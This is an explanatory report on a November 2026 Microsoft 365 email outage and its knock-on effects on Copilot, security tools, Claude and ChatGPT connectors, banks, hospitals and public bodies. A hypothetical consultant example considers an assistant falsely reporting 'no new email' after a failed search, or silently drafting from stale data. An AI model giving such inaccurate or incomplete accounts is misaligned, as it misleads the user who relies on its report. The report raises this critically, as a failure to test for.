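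Microsoft can change the waiting times in Outlook, but not in the mail apps that other companies build into many phones. Admitting users in groups works with any mail app. In the example, each group of 50,000 connects within a minute, and the gateway turns away the other phones until their turn. It has to refuse them using little computation, before setting up an encrypted connection, or the refusals will overload it.

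Microsoft's recovery used a version of this method. According to the preliminary report, engineers took groups of servers out of service, installed the fix, restarted them and returned them to service. The groups were very large, sometimes more than half of a region. Starting with a few machines, the usual precaution, would have exposed those machines to all the waiting requests, and engineers might not have been able to tell a good fix from a bad one under that load. In the invented gateway, half of the servers, once repaired, could carry the traffic even at the peak, with 68% more attempts.

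When installation began at 07:20, it was afternoon in Tokyo, the start of the working day in Paris and the middle of the night in New York. Microsoft therefore had several hours before American offices opened, and it needed most of them. The disruption officially ended 50 minutes before the next North American peak.

Attempts rose again at about 11:20, when Infoblox saw worldwide traffic begin to recover. Infoblox attributes the jump to waiting devices reconnecting at once. Many of them would also have had most of a day's mail to collect. A similar rush the previous night had knocked servers out again, but this time the recovery continued. By 18:10, near the busiest time of day, with North America at work, the gateway was carrying about 6% more email traffic than expected, according to CircleID. This is good outside evidence that the repair worked.

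### What happened to the email

Stored mail was safe, but email sent during the outage was at greater risk. Its fate depended on where it was waiting.

When someone outside Microsoft emails a Microsoft 365 user, the sender's mail server contacts Microsoft's and gets a numbered reply. Codes that begin with 5 mean permanent refusal, and the sender's server returns the message with an error notice (a bounce). Codes that begin with 4 mean a temporary problem, so the sender's server keeps the message and tries again later. *Microsoft Outage EX1550543*, a post by the email-security company DMARCguard, reports that Microsoft's servers were answering with 451 and 421, both temporary codes. Much of the missing mail was therefore waiting on other companies' servers.

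The sender's server keeps trying to deliver a message until it reaches a time limit set by its operator, often several days but sometimes much less. If the limit is four hours, a message sent at 18:00 UTC on Thursday bounces at 22:00, long before the repair. If the limit is two days, the same message arrives on Friday or Saturday, and the sender may never know it was delayed.

Microsoft based its claim that email wasn't lost on the extra time it had given incoming messages before they would bounce, Office Watch explained on 16 November. This protects messages in queues that Microsoft controls, but it can't extend the time limit on somebody else's server.

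Microsoft's final report corrected reassuring early accounts of the outage. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), which quotes the news site Neowin, reports that some messages never reached their recipients. When a message bounces, the sender normally gets a notice and can send it again, but the recipient doesn't know it was sent. During this outage, a sender who also used Exchange Online might not have seen the notice until the next day.

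Office Watch told readers that desktop Outlook should have kept unsent messages in its Outbox and sent them once it reconnected. The phone apps may have failed to send messages, so Office Watch advised people to check with the recipients of any important messages from those two days.

Delayed mail continued to arrive after the gateway was working again, partly because senders' servers retry on their own schedules. If a server retries every four hours and its last attempt failed just before the repair, the message waits almost another four hours. Clearing this backlog was part of the work that kept the incident open into Saturday.

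## Copilot, Teams and Microsoft's security tools

Email was the only Microsoft 365 service that most users lost completely. In the rest of the suite, people mainly lost the functions that need a mailbox or a calendar.

In the executive summary of its final report, Microsoft describes the gateway failure as "disrupting Exchange Online and dependent features and services". This dependence explains why some less obvious services were among the fourteen affected. Microsoft To Do, a task-list program, stores tasks in the user's mailbox, and Power BI, which turns business data into charts, can email reports on a schedule. Both could lose these functions when Exchange Online failed, even if they were otherwise working.

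York University's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation* (2026), posted for staff and students in Toronto on 13 November, lists five services as "potentially impacted" and describes the trouble as "intermittent disruptions or reduced performance". Pingoru's *Heriot-Watt University* (2026), an outage-tracking website's copy of a Scottish university's notice to its staff and students, is specifically about Copilot.

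The table combines these notices with other accounts. The rows for Microsoft's security tools, Defender and Purview, are based mostly on how the products normally work, because the lists of affected services show that something failed but not what.

| Service | What stopped or became unreliable | What mostly kept working | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online | Reading, sending and receiving email; calendars; search | Storage of existing mail | 365Fanatic, Office Watch |
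| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Answers that use email, calendar or files; for some users, possibly all of Copilot Chat | Probably requests that need no stored data, if Copilot would load | Pingoru; inference from the design |
| Teams | Calendar and other functions that rely on Exchange Online | Chats and meetings, for most people | Office Watch, Infoblox |
| SharePoint and OneDrive | Some functions that rely on Exchange Online | Probably opening and saving files | Office Watch, Infoblox |
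| Defender | Probably alerts sent by email, and the removal of harmful messages from mailboxes | Probably the detection of threats on computers | Microsoft and York University for the fact of a fault; the rest is inference |
| Purview | Probably searches of mailboxes | Probably controls on files | Microsoft for the fact of a fault; the rest is inference |

### How Copilot uses a mailbox

The language model that writes Copilot's answers has no copy of the user's email. Other software has to fetch the relevant messages each time and give them to the model along with the request. Microsoft calls this grounding, and it works roughly as follows:

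1. The user types a request, and the orchestrator, the software that coordinates each answer, works out what information it needs.
2. If the request needs work data, the orchestrator searches the user's email, calendar, chats and files. It does this through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to data in Microsoft 365, and gets back only items that the user has permission to open.
3. The orchestrator adds the useful passages to the request and sends the whole text to the language model.
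4. The model writes an answer from that text, and Copilot displays it, often with links to the messages or files.

The outage interrupted the second step. Copilot's trouble with email suggests that its requests passed through the public gateway, or relied on another service that used it, even though Copilot runs on Microsoft's own computers.

People who used Copilot Chat without a paid Copilot licence were less exposed to the outage. Without the licence, most answers come from the web and from whatever the user pastes or uploads, so fewer requests need the mailbox.

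### Two requests during the outage

Suppose a manager in Chicago asked Copilot at noon (18:00 UTC) on 12 November to summarise that morning's email. On an ordinary day, Copilot's orchestrator might search the mailbox, find 40 messages of 150 words each and pass those 6,000 words to the model. But email traffic had been collapsing for nearly half an hour, so the search probably couldn't reach the mailbox and the model would have had nothing to summarise.

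The best result would have been a plain message that Copilot couldn't reach the email. A summary based on partial search results would have been worse, because it could read as smoothly as a complete one. If the search found only four of the 40 messages, the manager would have no easy way to notice that the rest were missing. It isn't known whether Copilot gave anyone an incomplete answer like this during the outage.

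The manager then pastes in a paragraph and asks Copilot to rewrite it. This time the request already contains all the text the model needs, so the orchestrator can skip the search. As long as Copilot opens and responds, the result should be the same as usual.

Many requests need several kinds of data. To prepare someone for a meeting, Copilot might use the calendar to find the subject and the guests, SharePoint for a budget document and Teams for last week's discussion. Without the calendar entry, it may be unable to identify the right document or discussion, even if it can reach both. The user might still get a good answer by naming the budget document in the request.

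This distinction between requests is an inference from Copilot's design. Microsoft's phrase "dependent features and services" is consistent with it but doesn't separate one kind of request from another, and the Heriot-Watt notice shows that the effects didn't always follow the distinction. The university posted the notice at 01:30 UTC on 13 November, about nine hours into the outage. According to Pingoru's copy, Copilot Chat might not open or answer at all, in a browser or the desktop app. For anyone affected this way, the request with the pasted paragraph would have failed too.

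There are at least two possible reasons. Copilot Chat may have loaded part of its own page through the faulty gateway. It also normally saves a record of each conversation in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, so that employers can meet their legal duties to retain records. Even a request that reads no email therefore writes to Exchange Online. A failure to save the record could have stopped the answer from appearing, though that would be a poor design.

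The notice also listed files among the data Copilot might not reach, although SharePoint and OneDrive had moved to working servers. 365Fanatic reports that search was degraded, which may explain why. A person who knows where a document is can open it directly, but Copilot usually has to search for it first.

Heriot-Watt wrote only that users "may" have these problems and gave no numbers. Most likely, requests about email and calendars failed for most people while the gateway was down, and requests with pasted text worked for only some people.

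### Why email couldn't change gateways

Infoblox quotes Charles Lamanna's statement that the other main services "failed out of the faulty network gateway infrastructure". Teams may have returned to the alternate gateway, which it had stopped using about 15 hours before the outage. If so, Microsoft must already have dealt with the problem that caused the earlier switch.

Exchange Online had to stay on its existing gateway "for scale reasons", a phrase Office Watch quotes. The simplest reading is that the other gateway was too small. Email puts a heavy load on a gateway even when nobody is reading it, because Outlook and many phone apps keep connections open all day so that new messages appear at once, and each open connection uses some server memory. A file service does more of its work when somebody opens or saves a file.

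At the North American peak, Exchange Online puts 100 normal shares of load on the invented gateway from the earlier sections, and Teams puts 10. Suppose the alternate gateway can carry 40 shares and is already carrying 20. The table shows what happens when different services move there.

| What moves to the alternate gateway (all figures invented) | Total load | Share of its capacity |
|---|---|---|
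| Nothing | 20 | 50% |
| Teams | 30 | 75% |
| Teams, the file services and the Office apps | 38 | 95% |
| Exchange Online alone | 120 | 300% |
| Exchange Online, with 68% more attempts | 188 | 470% |

In this example, automatic failover of email would also have brought down the second gateway, and with it Teams and the file services. Keeping Exchange Online on the failed servers probably protected everything else, by acting as the kind of barrier that should have existed between regions.

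Microsoft could have moved some of the email to the alternate gateway, which has room for 20 more shares, enough for a fifth of Exchange Online's load on an ordinary day. Repeated attempts from users' devices would have reduced that fifth to about an eighth. Microsoft would have had to choose which customers got their email back, and everyone would have lost meetings and files because Teams and the file services couldn't have moved there too. Restoring email to hospitals and emergency services might have justified this, but only if Microsoft could quickly separate their traffic from the rest.

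A full second route for email would need a gateway more than three times as large as the one in the example, and most of it would sit idle on a normal day, so the decision not to build one is understandable. But without that route, having two differently built gateways, which should keep one defect from stopping everything, gave the least protection to email, the largest service.

### Were Teams and Copilot down?

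News reports often group Teams and Copilot with Outlook, as if all three had failed in the same way. *Microsoft Outlook outage, Teams and Copilot down for nearly 10 hours* (Gupta, 2026) is the clearest example. The duration in its headline is also doubtful, because Gupta last updated the article at 00:08 UTC on 13 November, less than eight hours after Microsoft's official start time for the outage.

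Kentik's data are hard to reconcile with a general failure of Teams. Traffic to Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive followed its normal daily pattern, and Infoblox's charts show the same for Office 365. If Teams had stopped for most users, its traffic should have dropped sharply during the American afternoon, when many people have meetings. The lack of a visible drop also suggests that Teams either moved off the gateway before the worst of the collapse or moved so quickly that few calls were cut off.

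But traffic can look normal even when a function that uses little data has failed. Suppose an office worker spends two hours a day on video calls at 1.5 megabits a second, which uses about 1,350 megabytes. If Teams also checks the calendar 50 times a day, at 100 kilobytes each, that adds 5 megabytes. A total failure of the calendar would then reduce this person's Teams traffic by less than 0.4%, too little to see on a chart.

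Video calls also complicate the comparison. Teams normally sends sound and pictures to its media servers over connections separate from the web connections it uses for chats and calendars, so much of the traffic that Kentik counted may never have depended on the faulty gateway. People who had lost their email may also have made more calls, which could have hidden a small drop in other traffic. The data are good evidence that calls and file transfers continued on a normal scale, but weaker evidence about chat, which generates little traffic. Office Watch separately reported that chats and meetings worked for most people.

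The charts don't show Copilot separately. Its traffic is mostly text, so even a complete failure might barely change the Office 365 total. Some users may have been unable to open Copilot, so the claim that it was down is harder to reject than the claim about Teams, but "partly down" would fit the evidence better.

Other coverage was more careful. On the first evening, *Multiple Microsoft 365 services are experiencing an outage* (Washenko, 2026) described Outlook and Teams as "among the platforms impacted". Telecompaper's *Microsoft 365 suffers worldwide outage* refers to "limited or complete unavailability" of Outlook, Teams and AI functions, wording that allows for differences between the services. By contrast, *Microsoft 365 services remain offline in global outage* (Kitson, 2026) described the services as still offline at 11:50 UTC on 13 November. That was about right for many people's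 email, which had begun to recover only half an hour earlier, but not for the whole suite.

Specialist accounts can also overstate the disruption to Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive. 365Fanatic opens its summary of the final report by describing Exchange Online and "a long list of other Microsoft 365 services" as unreachable for many customers for almost a full day.

The confusion probably began with Microsoft's lists of affected services, which include those with only minor faults. A headline writer working from such a list can easily turn "potentially impacted" into "down". Users' own experience probably added to the confusion, because someone who opens Teams and sees an empty calendar may reasonably conclude that Teams isn't working.

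### Security alerts

Defender and Purview, both on Microsoft's list, are important because a fault in them can conceal other problems. Microsoft Defender is a family of security products. The one York University listed, Defender XDR, collects warnings about computers, user accounts and email on one website, where security staff investigate them. Purview helps an organisation control and keep its data. For example, it can stop an employee from emailing confidential records or let a lawyer search old messages.

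Ticong (2026) raised the concern in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* that the outage had affected the delivery of critical security alerts. When Defender detects something suspicious, such as a login from an unexpected country, it creates an alert and shows it on its website. Customers can also have alerts sent by email or passed to other software. If a customer's mailboxes were in Exchange Online, the outage would have delayed the emails even when Defender had detected and recorded the threat.

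Gupta described Defender as down along with Teams and Copilot, which goes further than the evidence. Defender's antivirus program runs on the user's own computer and can block a harmful file without contacting a mailbox. Some parts of the Defender website may well have failed, but Defender's presence on the lists from Microsoft and York doesn't show that it stopped checking for attacks.

For some customers, a late email could still have been nearly as bad as no alert. Suppose Defender detected an intruder at 18:00 UTC on 12 November. An analyst watching the website could have acted within minutes. A small company whose only technician relied on email might have heard nothing until email started to recover at about 11:20 the next morning, more than 17 hours later. An intruder can copy a company's files or encrypt them for ransom in much less time.

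The technician's main difficulty is that, when no alerts arrive overnight, there is no obvious way to tell whether there were no attacks or the email failed. Anyone who knew that email had failed could have checked the Defender website directly. Teams was working for most people, so alerts sent straight to a Teams chat had a good chance of arriving, and text messages and phone calls didn't depend on Microsoft 365. But a customer has to set up Teams, text or phone alerts before an outage. Warnings from other companies' security products, backup software and any other system that sent them to an Exchange Online mailbox could also go missing unnoticed.

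Staff then had to deal with the backlog. Alerts from Thursday evening and early Friday might have arrived within seconds of each other, mixed with a day's ordinary mail. The order of arrival would have been a poor guide to the order of events, and some attacks might have progressed since the alert. Staff would have done better to work from the list on the Defender website, sorted by time of detection, and to use the emails only to check that nothing was missing.

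The outage may also have limited how security staff could respond to threats they already knew about. Defender can remove a harmful message from many inboxes at once, but it needs access to the mailboxes. For most of the outage, users couldn't open those messages on the server either, which reduced the risk. But they could still open copies already stored on a laptop or phone, and an employee could have clicked a link in one while the security team had no way to delete it.

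The most likely problem with Purview was an incomplete search. A lawyer or investigator who searched a company's mailboxes on 12 or 13 November may have received an error, which is inconvenient but obvious. A search that finished without covering every mailbox would be more serious, because the results could look complete. Anyone who relied on a search from those two days has good reason to run it again.

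## Claude and ChatGPT connections to Microsoft 365

Like Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT lost access to Microsoft 365 email. On 12 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their connectors to Microsoft 365 were failing.

### What the companies reported

Anthropic posted first, at 17:52 UTC, an hour and a half after Microsoft's official start time but only 17 minutes after Exchange Online traffic began to collapse. Claude Status' *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) warned of errors and slow responses. Requests for mail, SharePoint files, Teams chats and calendars might fail, and people setting up the connector might be unable to finish.

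OpenAI posted a notice under the same title 37 minutes later. *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (OpenAI, 2026) warned that new connections might be broken and that "tools are not working as expected". OpenAI's page gives the time as 1:29 p.m. without a time zone. A copy on a tracking site, *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (outages.live, 2026), gives 18:29 UTC, so OpenAI's page was showing New York time.

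Anthropic later blamed a Microsoft service incident and changed its description of the fault. *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show* (Mawson, 2026) reports that by midnight in South Africa (22:00 UTC), mail, calendar and search tools were failing for most requests. Anthropic no longer listed SharePoint and Teams chat as affected. This fits the Kentik data, in which traffic to both services looked normal. Anthropic may have first listed everything the connector could reach, before it knew which parts would keep working.

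The same update covered Claude for Outlook, which lets people use the assistant inside Microsoft's mail program. Anthropic wrote that it "remains affected" and promised another update when service returned. Europa Press' *ChatGPT y Claude presentan problemas para conectarse con Microsoft 365* (2026), published at 11:53 UTC on Friday, still described Claude for Outlook as affected and noted that OpenAI had given no cause for ChatGPT's problems. The timing leaves little doubt that ChatGPT's problems had the same cause as Claude's, but this is an inference.

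| Time (UTC) | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov, 17:52 | Anthropic reports connector errors | |
| 18:29 | | OpenAI reports connector errors |
| About 22:00 | Most mail, calendar and search requests fail | |
| 13 Nov, about 05:30 | | Incident still open after 11 hours |
| 14 Nov, 07:12 | Connector incident has probably closed by now | |
| 16 Nov, 00:18 | | Latest likely end of the connector incident |

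The last two times are limits, not times announced by the companies. *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026), from IsAIDownNow, another tracking site, shows a new entry for Claude starting at 07:12 UTC on Saturday, when some people couldn't sign up with an Apple account. The site combines overlapping faults into one entry, and this one lasted 115 hours and included unrelated model errors from two days later. If the connector incident had still been open on Saturday morning, the site would probably have added the Apple fault to that incident's entry.

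IsAIDownNow's *Is ChatGPT down right now?* lists problems that began at 18:30 UTC on 12 November and lasted 77 hours and 48 minutes, almost two days longer than Microsoft kept its incident open. Other ChatGPT faults may account for part of that time, or OpenAI may have been slow to close its notice, so the figure isn't good evidence that the connector failed for more than three days.

### Whether the assistants themselves failed

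Some coverage made the trouble sound wider than it was. Mawson wrote of "intermittent failures" in Claude and ChatGPT, and the headline of Stanciuc's *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (2026) refers to disrupted AI services, although both articles identify the connectors as the problem. Makhana Mornings' *Microsoft 365 connector failures expose AI’s shared dependencies* (2026) was more exact, distinguishing between an assistant that is available and one that can reach the information it needs for a task.

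The companies' notices support this distinction. OpenAI rated the fault as "degraded performance" and listed only ChatGPT's "Connectors/Apps" as affected, not conversations, web search or file uploads, which it tracks separately. Anthropic's notice also covered only the connector. The models continued to answer questions that didn't need Microsoft data.

Claude also had other problems on Friday. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Claude Login and Service Problems on Nov. 13* (2026), which relays a Gulf News report, some people couldn't log in to Claude's website or to Claude Code, its programming tool. A separate fault disrupted Claude Cowork and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach Claude. The login fault was fixed at 11:05 UTC, according to Europa Press. Anthropic listed these incidents separately from the connector's, and there is no evidence that Microsoft's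 outage caused them. Some people who couldn't use Claude that day may have been affected by Anthropic's own faults rather than by the outage.

Microsoft's final report lists only Microsoft products as affected, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published the number of users whose connectors failed.

### How a connector fetches an email

Connectors differ in detail, but one for Microsoft 365 generally works like this:

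1. The user chooses to connect Microsoft 365, and the assistant's website sends the browser to Microsoft's sign-in page. The password goes to Microsoft, not to Anthropic or OpenAI.
2. Microsoft shows what the connector wants to read, and the user agrees. In many organisations an administrator has to approve the connector first.
3. Microsoft gives the connector an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary pass. It usually expires after about an hour, and the connector then gets a new one without asking the user to sign in again.
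4. When the user asks about email, the model writes a short structured request, such as a search for messages from a particular sender. The model can't contact Microsoft itself.
5. The connector sends the request and the token to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface that Copilot also uses.
6. Graph checks the token and asks Exchange Online for the messages.
7. The connector gives the model the messages, or an error, as text. The model uses that text to write its answer.

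The permissions in the second step differ by type of data. *Common errors*, an unofficial guide to Claude's connector, lists Mail.Read for email, Chat.Read for Teams chats and Files.Read for files. These permissions are delegated, so the connector acts on the user's behalf and can open only what that user can open. They don't give it a separate way to reach the mailbox.

During the outage, the sixth step failed because the programming interfaces for reading mail relied on the same gateway as Outlook. The model could still write a request and the connector could send it, but Graph couldn't retrieve the messages. Anthropic mentioned slow responses, which suggests that some requests waited for an answer before they failed.

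The reason new connections also failed is less clear, since Microsoft didn't list its sign-in service among those affected. The connector may finish its setup by requesting a little data as a test. If that test failed, the user would see a failed connection even though the sign-in had worked.

A user could easily have mistaken the outage for a permission problem. For a permission error, the guide recommends opening the same message directly in Microsoft 365 to confirm that the user has access to it. On 12 November, if webmail couldn't open the mailbox either, the fault was probably Microsoft's, and changing the connector's settings wouldn't have helped. Removing the connector and adding it again, which users often try first, could have made things worse, because the new connection might not have completed until the service recovered.

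### One request during the outage

Suppose a consultant in New York asks Claude at 1:30 p.m. on 12 November (18:30 UTC) to find a client's latest email and draft a reply. The previous week, the client offered $40,000 for eight weeks' work, and the consultant pasted that message into the same conversation. That morning, before the outage, the client wrote again to ask for the work in six weeks.

Claude uses the connector to search for the client's newest message, but Graph can't reach the mailbox, and an error comes back perhaps 30 seconds later. Claude now has last week's email and the error. What it does next depends on its training and its developers' instructions.

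Claude usually helps most by reporting the error. The consultant then learns within a minute that Claude couldn't search the mailbox, and can look for the message elsewhere. Desktop Outlook keeps copies of mail on the computer, so the consultant may still find Thursday's email there and paste it into the conversation. Claude can then draft the reply.

If a search fails, the model can correctly write "I couldn't search your email", but "I found no new email from this client" would be false, and the consultant might believe it. The connector can cause this mistake by turning a failed search into an empty list of results, because the model then can't distinguish the failure from a week with no new email.

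An assistant might instead keep trying. Exchange Online traffic didn't begin to recover until about 11:20 UTC the next day, almost 17 hours after the consultant's request. An assistant that tried every 30 seconds would have made about 2,000 further attempts by then. One that waited a minute before the first retry and doubled the wait each time, up to an hour, would have made only 21. Its next attempt would have come at 11:33, so the longer waits would have delayed the consultant very little.

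The amount of computing each attempt takes depends on which software makes it. A connector needs little computing to repeat a request without involving the model. If the model has to reprocess a 5,000-word conversation every time, 2,000 attempts require it to process about 10 million words, while 21 attempts require about 105,000. With either number of attempts, the consultant gets no draft on Thursday unless the assistant also reports the problem.

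Repeating a search is harmless to the mailbox, and the email permission in the guide is read-only. Retrying is riskier when an assistant has permission to send email. Suppose Exchange Online accepts a message but its confirmation doesn't get back through the overloaded gateway. The assistant receives an error and sends the message again, so the client gets it twice. Developers can prevent this by giving each message a unique number that lets the server recognise a repeat, or by having the assistant check the Sent folder before retrying.

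The third possibility is that Claude answers without the missing data. It could draft a polite acceptance of eight weeks' work based on last week's email. The draft would look finished, and the consultant might not notice that it ignored the client's new deadline. With email down, the reply would wait in desktop Outlook's Outbox, perhaps until Friday morning, which would leave time to catch the mistake, but nothing would prompt the consultant to check.

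Claude could still offer the same draft and say clearly that it was based on last week's email because the search had failed. This might be all the consultant needed for a request that depended less on the newest email, such as a general description of the consultant's services.

Even a successful search could have misled the consultant after the repair. Suppose the client wrote again on Thursday evening to cancel the project, but the client's mail server didn't deliver the message until Saturday. On Friday afternoon, Claude's search would correctly return Thursday morning's email as the latest in the mailbox, with no error to report. Claude could warn about delayed mail only if it had information about the outage.

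The status notices don't show how often Claude or ChatGPT responded in each of these ways. Makhana Mornings recommends that businesses test whether a whole task can continue, not only whether the model responds. An administrator could partly test this by withdrawing the Mail.Read permission from a test account and then making the consultant's request. This would show whether the assistant reports a failed search honestly, but not how it handles a slow or intermittent service, because a missing permission normally produces an immediate refusal.

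### Whether switching assistants would have helped

Paying for a second AI assistant as a backup wouldn't have helped the consultant find the client's email on 12 November. Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT come from competing companies, but all three would have had to get the message from the same mailbox in Exchange Online. Jacqui Muller, a researcher at the South African college Belgium Campus iTversity, told Mawson that the outage was particularly significant because the disruption spread so quickly to third-party AI platforms.

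A simple calculation shows how much protection a second supplier gives. Mawson cites an estimate by the monitoring site Openuptime that OpenAI's services worked about 98.3% of the time over 90 days. The calculation assumes that each of three assistants is that reliable, that they fail independently, and that email is unreachable for 18 hours in the same 90 days, roughly the length of the near-total failure in November.

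| Assistants available | Time lost in 90 days, for tasks that need no Microsoft data | Time lost in 90 days, for tasks that need email |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 37 hours | About 54 hours |
| Two | About 37 minutes | About 18.6 hours |
| Three | Less than a minute | About 18 hours |

A second assistant saves about 36 hours in both columns, so it's worth having even for work that depends on email. A third saves only about 37 minutes, and adding more can't reduce the loss in the last column below 18 hours.

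The calculation probably overstates the time lost to the assistants' own faults, because many incidents affect only one feature. Reliability estimates also depend on what a site counts. Openuptime based its figure on 20 incidents, while outages.live counted 36 at OpenAI over 90 days. The assistants also may not fail independently, since they can share suppliers other than Microsoft.

Switching between Claude and ChatGPT could have solved some faults in the days around the outage. Some customers couldn't start new tasks with OpenAI's Workspace Agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes, a problem that ended about eight hours before Microsoft's trouble began. A business that also had Claude could have moved some of that work there. On Friday morning, people who couldn't log in to Claude could have used ChatGPT for anything that didn't involve Microsoft data.

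During the outage, people could still use Claude and ChatGPT to write code, search the web, analyse an uploaded spreadsheet or rewrite a pasted paragraph. Some Copilot users may have been unable to open Copilot Chat, and they could have regained these functions by switching to either assistant. The consultant could also have found Thursday's email on the laptop and pasted it into one of them.

To keep doing tasks that need email during an outage, a business would need another way to reach its messages rather than another model to read them. It could keep a current copy of its mail with a different company and connect an assistant to that copy. This would cost money and put confidential mail in a second place that the business would have to secure. The copy would have contained everything that reached the mailbox before the outage, including the client's Thursday morning email, but not the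 messages still waiting on other companies' servers.

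## What customers lost

According to Channel Africa's *Faxes, phones* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, most large institutions kept their core systems running on 13 November, but trading and office work slowed in places. People went back to telephones and fax machines. How much an organisation lost depended largely on how much of its work relied on mailboxes.

### Banks

Email failed in Hong Kong in the middle of the night and was still down when offices opened on Friday. According to Stanciuc, the people affected there included bankers at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs who spoke to CNN. The working day began a few hours later in London, where Butcher interviewed several unnamed bankers for *Bankers struck by Outlook outage*.

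One senior banker, who helps clients borrow by selling bonds, felt "paralysed" because everyone exchanged documents through Outlook. The banker planned to spend the rest of the day meeting clients in coffee shops. Others couldn't email clients or schedule new Teams meetings. Teams calls still worked for some, and one banker was dialling into meetings arranged earlier and hoping the others would turn up.

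The banks told their staff not to use unauthorised channels, which ruled out personal email such as Gmail. Regulators generally require banks to keep records of business messages, and a bank can't easily do that with an employee's private account. In Singapore, a sales trader at the brokerage CMC Markets said staff relied more on phone calls and WhatsApp, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story. That didn't necessarily break any rule, since some firms have approved WhatsApp and archive the messages.

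Traders had an easier day than the bankers who arrange deals, because traders could use the chat service on their Bloomberg terminals. Trading continued in Tokyo too, but a bond strategist at BNP Paribas Asset Management described a growing queue of confirmations, the messages in which the two sides of a trade check that their records match.

Suppose a client orders 10,000 shares by phone and the trader hears 100,000. An email summary would normally reveal the mistake within minutes. If nobody notices until the next day, and the price has fallen by 50 cents by then, the extra 90,000 shares have lost $45,000. In Sydney, UBS's head of execution sales for Australia and New Zealand added checks of trade summaries, presumably to catch errors like this.

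EconoTimes also reports that some banks in Singapore couldn't complete financing deals and that Workhorse, an American truck maker, postponed its earnings release. These were delays, and a deal that closes on Monday instead may cost the bank very little. The London bond banker thought everything would be fine if the outage lasted only a day.

### Hospitals and pharmacies

The most serious reported harm was to patients in the United Kingdom. openDemocracy (2026) wrote in a short post on 25 November that almost all NHS trusts, the public bodies that run most hospital services in England, lost email. Some staff used paper records, and hospitals cancelled some appointments and operations, including caesareans. The post doesn't name the hospitals or give the number of cancellations.

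Health services were more reassuring during the outage. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) quotes the NHS as saying it was working to keep critical services and appointments going. Unity Health Toronto, a hospital network, lost some email but said patient care was unaffected. Despite its headline, The Irish Times' *HSE services affected as global Microsoft outage hits Ireland* (2026) says Ireland's public health service reported no effect on services "so far". These statements don't necessarily conflict with openDemocracy's account, because a national press office may not know on Friday morning that one hospital has just postponed an operation.

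In north-east Scotland, some family doctors lost access to Vision, the system that holds their patients' records. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Schools, NHS services and GP practices across Scotland disrupted*, called this the clearest clinical effect reported in Scotland by Friday morning. A doctor without the record can't easily check a patient's allergies or current medicines. The local health board, NHS Grampian, said its phones and all its systems other than email were working normally. Both accounts may be right, because most family doctors in Britain run their own practices under contract to the NHS. It isn't clear why the doctors lost access to Vision. Microsoft doesn't make it, but the practices may have reached it through a Microsoft product.

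Pharmacies couldn't open their NHS email, which cut off communication with doctors' practices and some patients, according to the National Pharmacy Association (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmacies around the country affected by Microsoft outage*). A pharmacist with a question about a dose would have had to phone the practice. Patients were probably phoning too, because many health services had asked them not to use email (Lowden and Pye, 2026, *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*).

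Northern Ireland should have been less exposed than the rest of the UK, because its health service buys technology regionally and doesn't rely mainly on Microsoft. England is becoming more dependent on Microsoft. Lowden and Pye note that its NHS agreed this year to give half a million clinicians and support staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, which relies on the same mailboxes.

### Police, courts and governments

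O'Sullivan counted 18 Scottish public bodies that had problems, mostly with email, Teams and web contact forms. They included 13 of Scotland's 32 councils and CalMac, the state-owned ferry operator. The table gives four examples from Scotland and elsewhere.

| Public body | What stopped | What still worked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police Scotland | Incoming email and online forms | The 999 and 101 phone lines | O'Sullivan |
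| City of Edinburgh Council | All email and some online forms | Phones; the council told parents to call schools | O'Sullivan |
| UK Supreme Court | Incoming email | The court's online portal and contact forms | ABC News |
| City of Baltimore | Prompt delivery of email | City services | ABC News |

The Supreme Court's contact forms worked, but Police Scotland's didn't, probably because many web forms email what visitors type to a shared mailbox and stop working when the mailbox does. A form that saves the text in a separate database can keep accepting it, but most visitors can't tell which kind they are using.

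Police Scotland also warned that it might be slow to answer forms sent in the previous 24 hours. Someone who had reported a theft online on Thursday evening could have assumed that an officer was already dealing with it. Other police forces couldn't receive online crime reports either, according to openDemocracy, and asked people to phone instead.

*Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by BNN Bloomberg, lists police emergency calls and court operations among the services disrupted. Emergency calls were not disrupted everywhere. Scotland's lines worked, and *Massive Microsoft outage puts Singapore businesses' contingency plans to the test* (Lim, 2026) reports that Singapore's government technology agency said emergency services there remained fully operational.

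The evidence about travel is more limited. Harper (2026), in *Microsoft outage stretches beyond 16 hours, disrupting work for millions worldwide*, mentions flight operators as a group, and Ubergizmo's *Outlook, Teams, And Copilot Are Down* (2026) refers to email and booking delays at international transport networks. The ferry operator CalMac is better documented, but the outage mostly affected non-frontline systems in Scotland, so CalMac's inclusion in the count doesn't mean that ferries stopped.

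### How much of the working day it took

Few organisations announced exactly when their email came back, but the overall timings indicate how much office time was at risk. Microsoft's official disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, so it covered almost exactly one working day for offices open on both Thursday and Friday. The near-total failure lasted from about 17:35 to 11:20 UTC the next day, according to Kentik's traffic data, and affected office hours in some cities much more than in others.

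| City (offices open 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.) | Office hours within Microsoft's official times | Office hours within the near-total failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 8 h | 8 h |
| Los Angeles | 8 h | 7 h 25 min |
| New York | 7 h 50 min | 4 h 25 min |
| London | 7 h 50 min | 2 h 20 min |
| Riyadh (Friday is part of the weekend) | None | None |

The London figure in the last column is probably too low for many people, because email returned in waves after 11:20. Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* describes the NHS as having no email all day. Friday was still clearly worse in Hong Kong, where email began to return only after offices had closed, than in London, where it began to return before lunch.

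### How many people were affected

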